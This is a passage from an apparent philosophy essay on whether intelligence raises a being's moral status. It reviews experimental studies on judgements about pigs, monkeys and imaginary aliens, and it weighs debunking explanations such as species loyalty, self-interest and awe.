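Adults may have been taught a prejudice that children don't yet have, but they might equally have learned something that children haven't yet understood, as they have about money and medicine. We would need another reason to think that species doesn't matter before we could call the change a loss.

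### Clever pigs

People may also ignore intelligence when it is inconvenient. Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals’ Minds Matter Less*, told 59 Americans about "trablans", imaginary animals that scientists find on another planet and consider eating. When the trablans were clever, 93.5 per cent voted against hunting them, compared with 60.7 per cent when they were stupid.

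In a second study, 143 people in Britain who ate pork read that pigs, tapirs or trablans were either cleverer or less clever than dogs. They then rated how guilty they would feel about eating the animal and how wrong it would be, among other things. Piazza and Loughnan used the answers to calculate a score for moral standing between 0 and 100.

| Animal | Less clever | Cleverer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
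| Pig | 43.7 | 52.7 | 9.0 |
| Tapir | 62.2 | 78.3 | 16.1 |
| Trablan | 54.4 | 77.2 | 22.8 |

Cleverness significantly raised the scores of tapirs and trablans but not those of pigs, a pattern consistent with self-serving reasoning. However, the effect of cleverness did not differ significantly between the three animals, so the study doesn't establish that intelligence matters less to people when the animal is a pig.

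A third study, with 117 people, gives better evidence. Some participants judged pigs for themselves, and others predicted the judgements of John, a dog owner whose favourite food is bacon. Information that pigs are clever raised the moral standing participants expected John to give pigs from 29.3 to 59.6. Among those judging for themselves, ratings rose only from 33.5 to 42.9, and this time the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Faunalytics' *Meat Consumption, Moral Reasoning, And Age* describes a similar study about cows, in which adults again expected John to change his judgement but did not change their own, while children gave similar answers for John and for themselves.

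### Explaining the verdict away

Suppose a father is certain that his daughter is the best violinist in her school, and would be just as certain however badly she played. She may still be the best, but his opinion is no evidence that she is. Someone who offers a debunking explanation of a moral judgement tries to show that it is like the father's opinion, because we would make it whether or not it was true. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, consider whether findings like these debunk common intuitions about the moral status of animals.

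Loyalty to our own species is the best supported of these explanations. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019), in *The moral standing of animals*, found that people value some species less than others even after accounting for beliefs about the animals' intelligence and sentience. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, report that people who rank humans above animals also tend to favour hierarchies among human groups, an attitude also associated with racism and sexism.

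If the more intelligent being is human, loyalty to our own species could explain much of why people judge killing it to be worse than killing a sparrow. Loyalty explains much less if the being is an alien. In another experiment in *Humans first*, participants said what a human rescuer should do when two aliens from different but equally intelligent species need help. With no human in need of help, 95.2 per cent said the rescuer should toss a coin.

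A bias against animals could still affect the comparison with an alien. Caviola and colleagues described monkeys and Atlans as having the same mental capacities, yet 81.8 per cent of participants would save a human rather than a monkey, and only 63.3 per cent would save a human rather than an Atlan. Participants saw the monkeys as much more animal-like. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, but it matters here because a sparrow is plainly an animal and we may not picture the more intelligent being as one. We can remove this bias by making both victims sparrows, one with an extraordinary mind. The adults' choices between two monkeys suggest that many people would still favour the cleverer sparrow.

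Self-interest does not explain the verdict well, even though ranking beings by intelligence puts humans above every animal we eat. Participants gained nothing by sparing clever trablans or saving the cleverer of two monkeys. Self-interest better explains why people stop caring about intelligence when the animal is a pig. That is hypocritical, but it doesn't show that intelligence is morally irrelevant.

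A more serious challenge comes from the benefits of cooperation. In *Humans first*, Caviola and colleagues suggest that people evolved to show others that they are fair, because this attracts partners. Only fairly intelligent beings can understand such a signal, so our ancestors had less to gain by seeming fair to sparrows. Bentham similarly attributed the law's neglect of animals to their inability to make themselves feared. If this is why we value intelligent beings, we would think destroying one much worse than killing a sparrow even if intelligence had no moral weight. The explanation would therefore undermine that judgement whatever the intelligent being's species. But it is speculative, and Caviola and colleagues say there is little direct evidence for or against it.

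The same account casts doubt on step 1 of the argument, that harming the sparrow is wrong because of what the act does to the sparrow. Someone who kills a bird for nothing may lack empathy and so be dangerous to people, which would give us reason to condemn him even if the bird didn't matter. So anyone who uses this account to dismiss our respect for intelligence, but still trusts our pity for the sparrow, has to explain why the two should be treated differently.

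The verdict may also come from awe. We easily imagine a far more intelligent being as powerful, and it may impress us as a hurricane does. Most people would probably feel worse about shooting an eagle than a sparrow, even if the eagle were no cleverer and would lose no more by dying. To reduce awe, we can imagine that the intelligent being is small, weak and unable to affect anything outside its room. If destroying it then seems only slightly worse than killing the sparrow, our first verdict came mostly from the power we imagined it had. The experiments don't settle whether awe explains the verdict, though it is hard to believe that it explains a preference for a monkey that can talk and solve puzzles.

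### When imagination fails

Thought experiments work only if people imagine what they are told to. In the first chimpanzee experiment, Caviola and colleagues excluded 41 people who rated the chimpanzees' mental capacities lower than the humans', although the instructions said they were the same. The results followed the same pattern when the researchers included these people, and when they also excluded those who thought chimpanzees could suffer less. So the preference for humans doesn't seem to come just from misunderstanding the story.

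It may be harder to imagine a mind without feelings. *Zombie Intuitions* uses experimental research to challenge the widely shared judgement that zombies are conceivable. Smithies suspects that people who try to imagine a zombie or a Vulcan may give it feelings without noticing. That would weaken Chalmers's verdicts about Vulcans but not the sparrow verdict, because both victims in the original comparison can suffer.

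Our judgement about the sparrow is more likely to be distorted because we find it hard to imagine that both victims have the same amount to lose. Even if we stipulate that they do, we may still picture the intelligent being's unfinished projects and the sparrow's next meal. We would then correctly identify which killing does more harm but mistake the reason. Telling participants that two monkeys feel pain equally doesn't solve this problem, and in their 2025 study Caviola and colleagues list lifespan and well-being among the factors they didn't control.

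### Starting from somewhere

A defender of the sparrow verdict can reply that every theory of value starts from judgements it can't prove. Hedonists rely on the judgement that pain is bad, and evolution could explain that judgement too, since animals that hated pain avoided injury and left more offspring. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a moral judgement, hedonism would have no better foundation than the view that intelligence matters.

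This reply works against sceptics who reject intuitions only when they dislike them, but it doesn't make all intuitions equally reliable. Hedonists can say that we know pain is bad by feeling it, though Kammerer doubts that this experience is trustworthy. They can also point out that hardly anyone denies agony is bad, whereas nearly half the participants in one experiment thought it equally right to save the more or the less intelligent of two humans. Agreement doesn't prove a judgement true, but a theory that starts from a disputed judgement needs more support from elsewhere.

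Psychologists could test the sparrow verdict more directly with a version of McMahan's comparison between the cow and the person with a week to live. Suppose we can save only one of two monkeys from a painless death today, and the clever one will die tomorrow anyway, while the less clever one has ten good years left. If most people save the less clever monkey, their preference for saving clever victims probably depended on what those victims had to lose.
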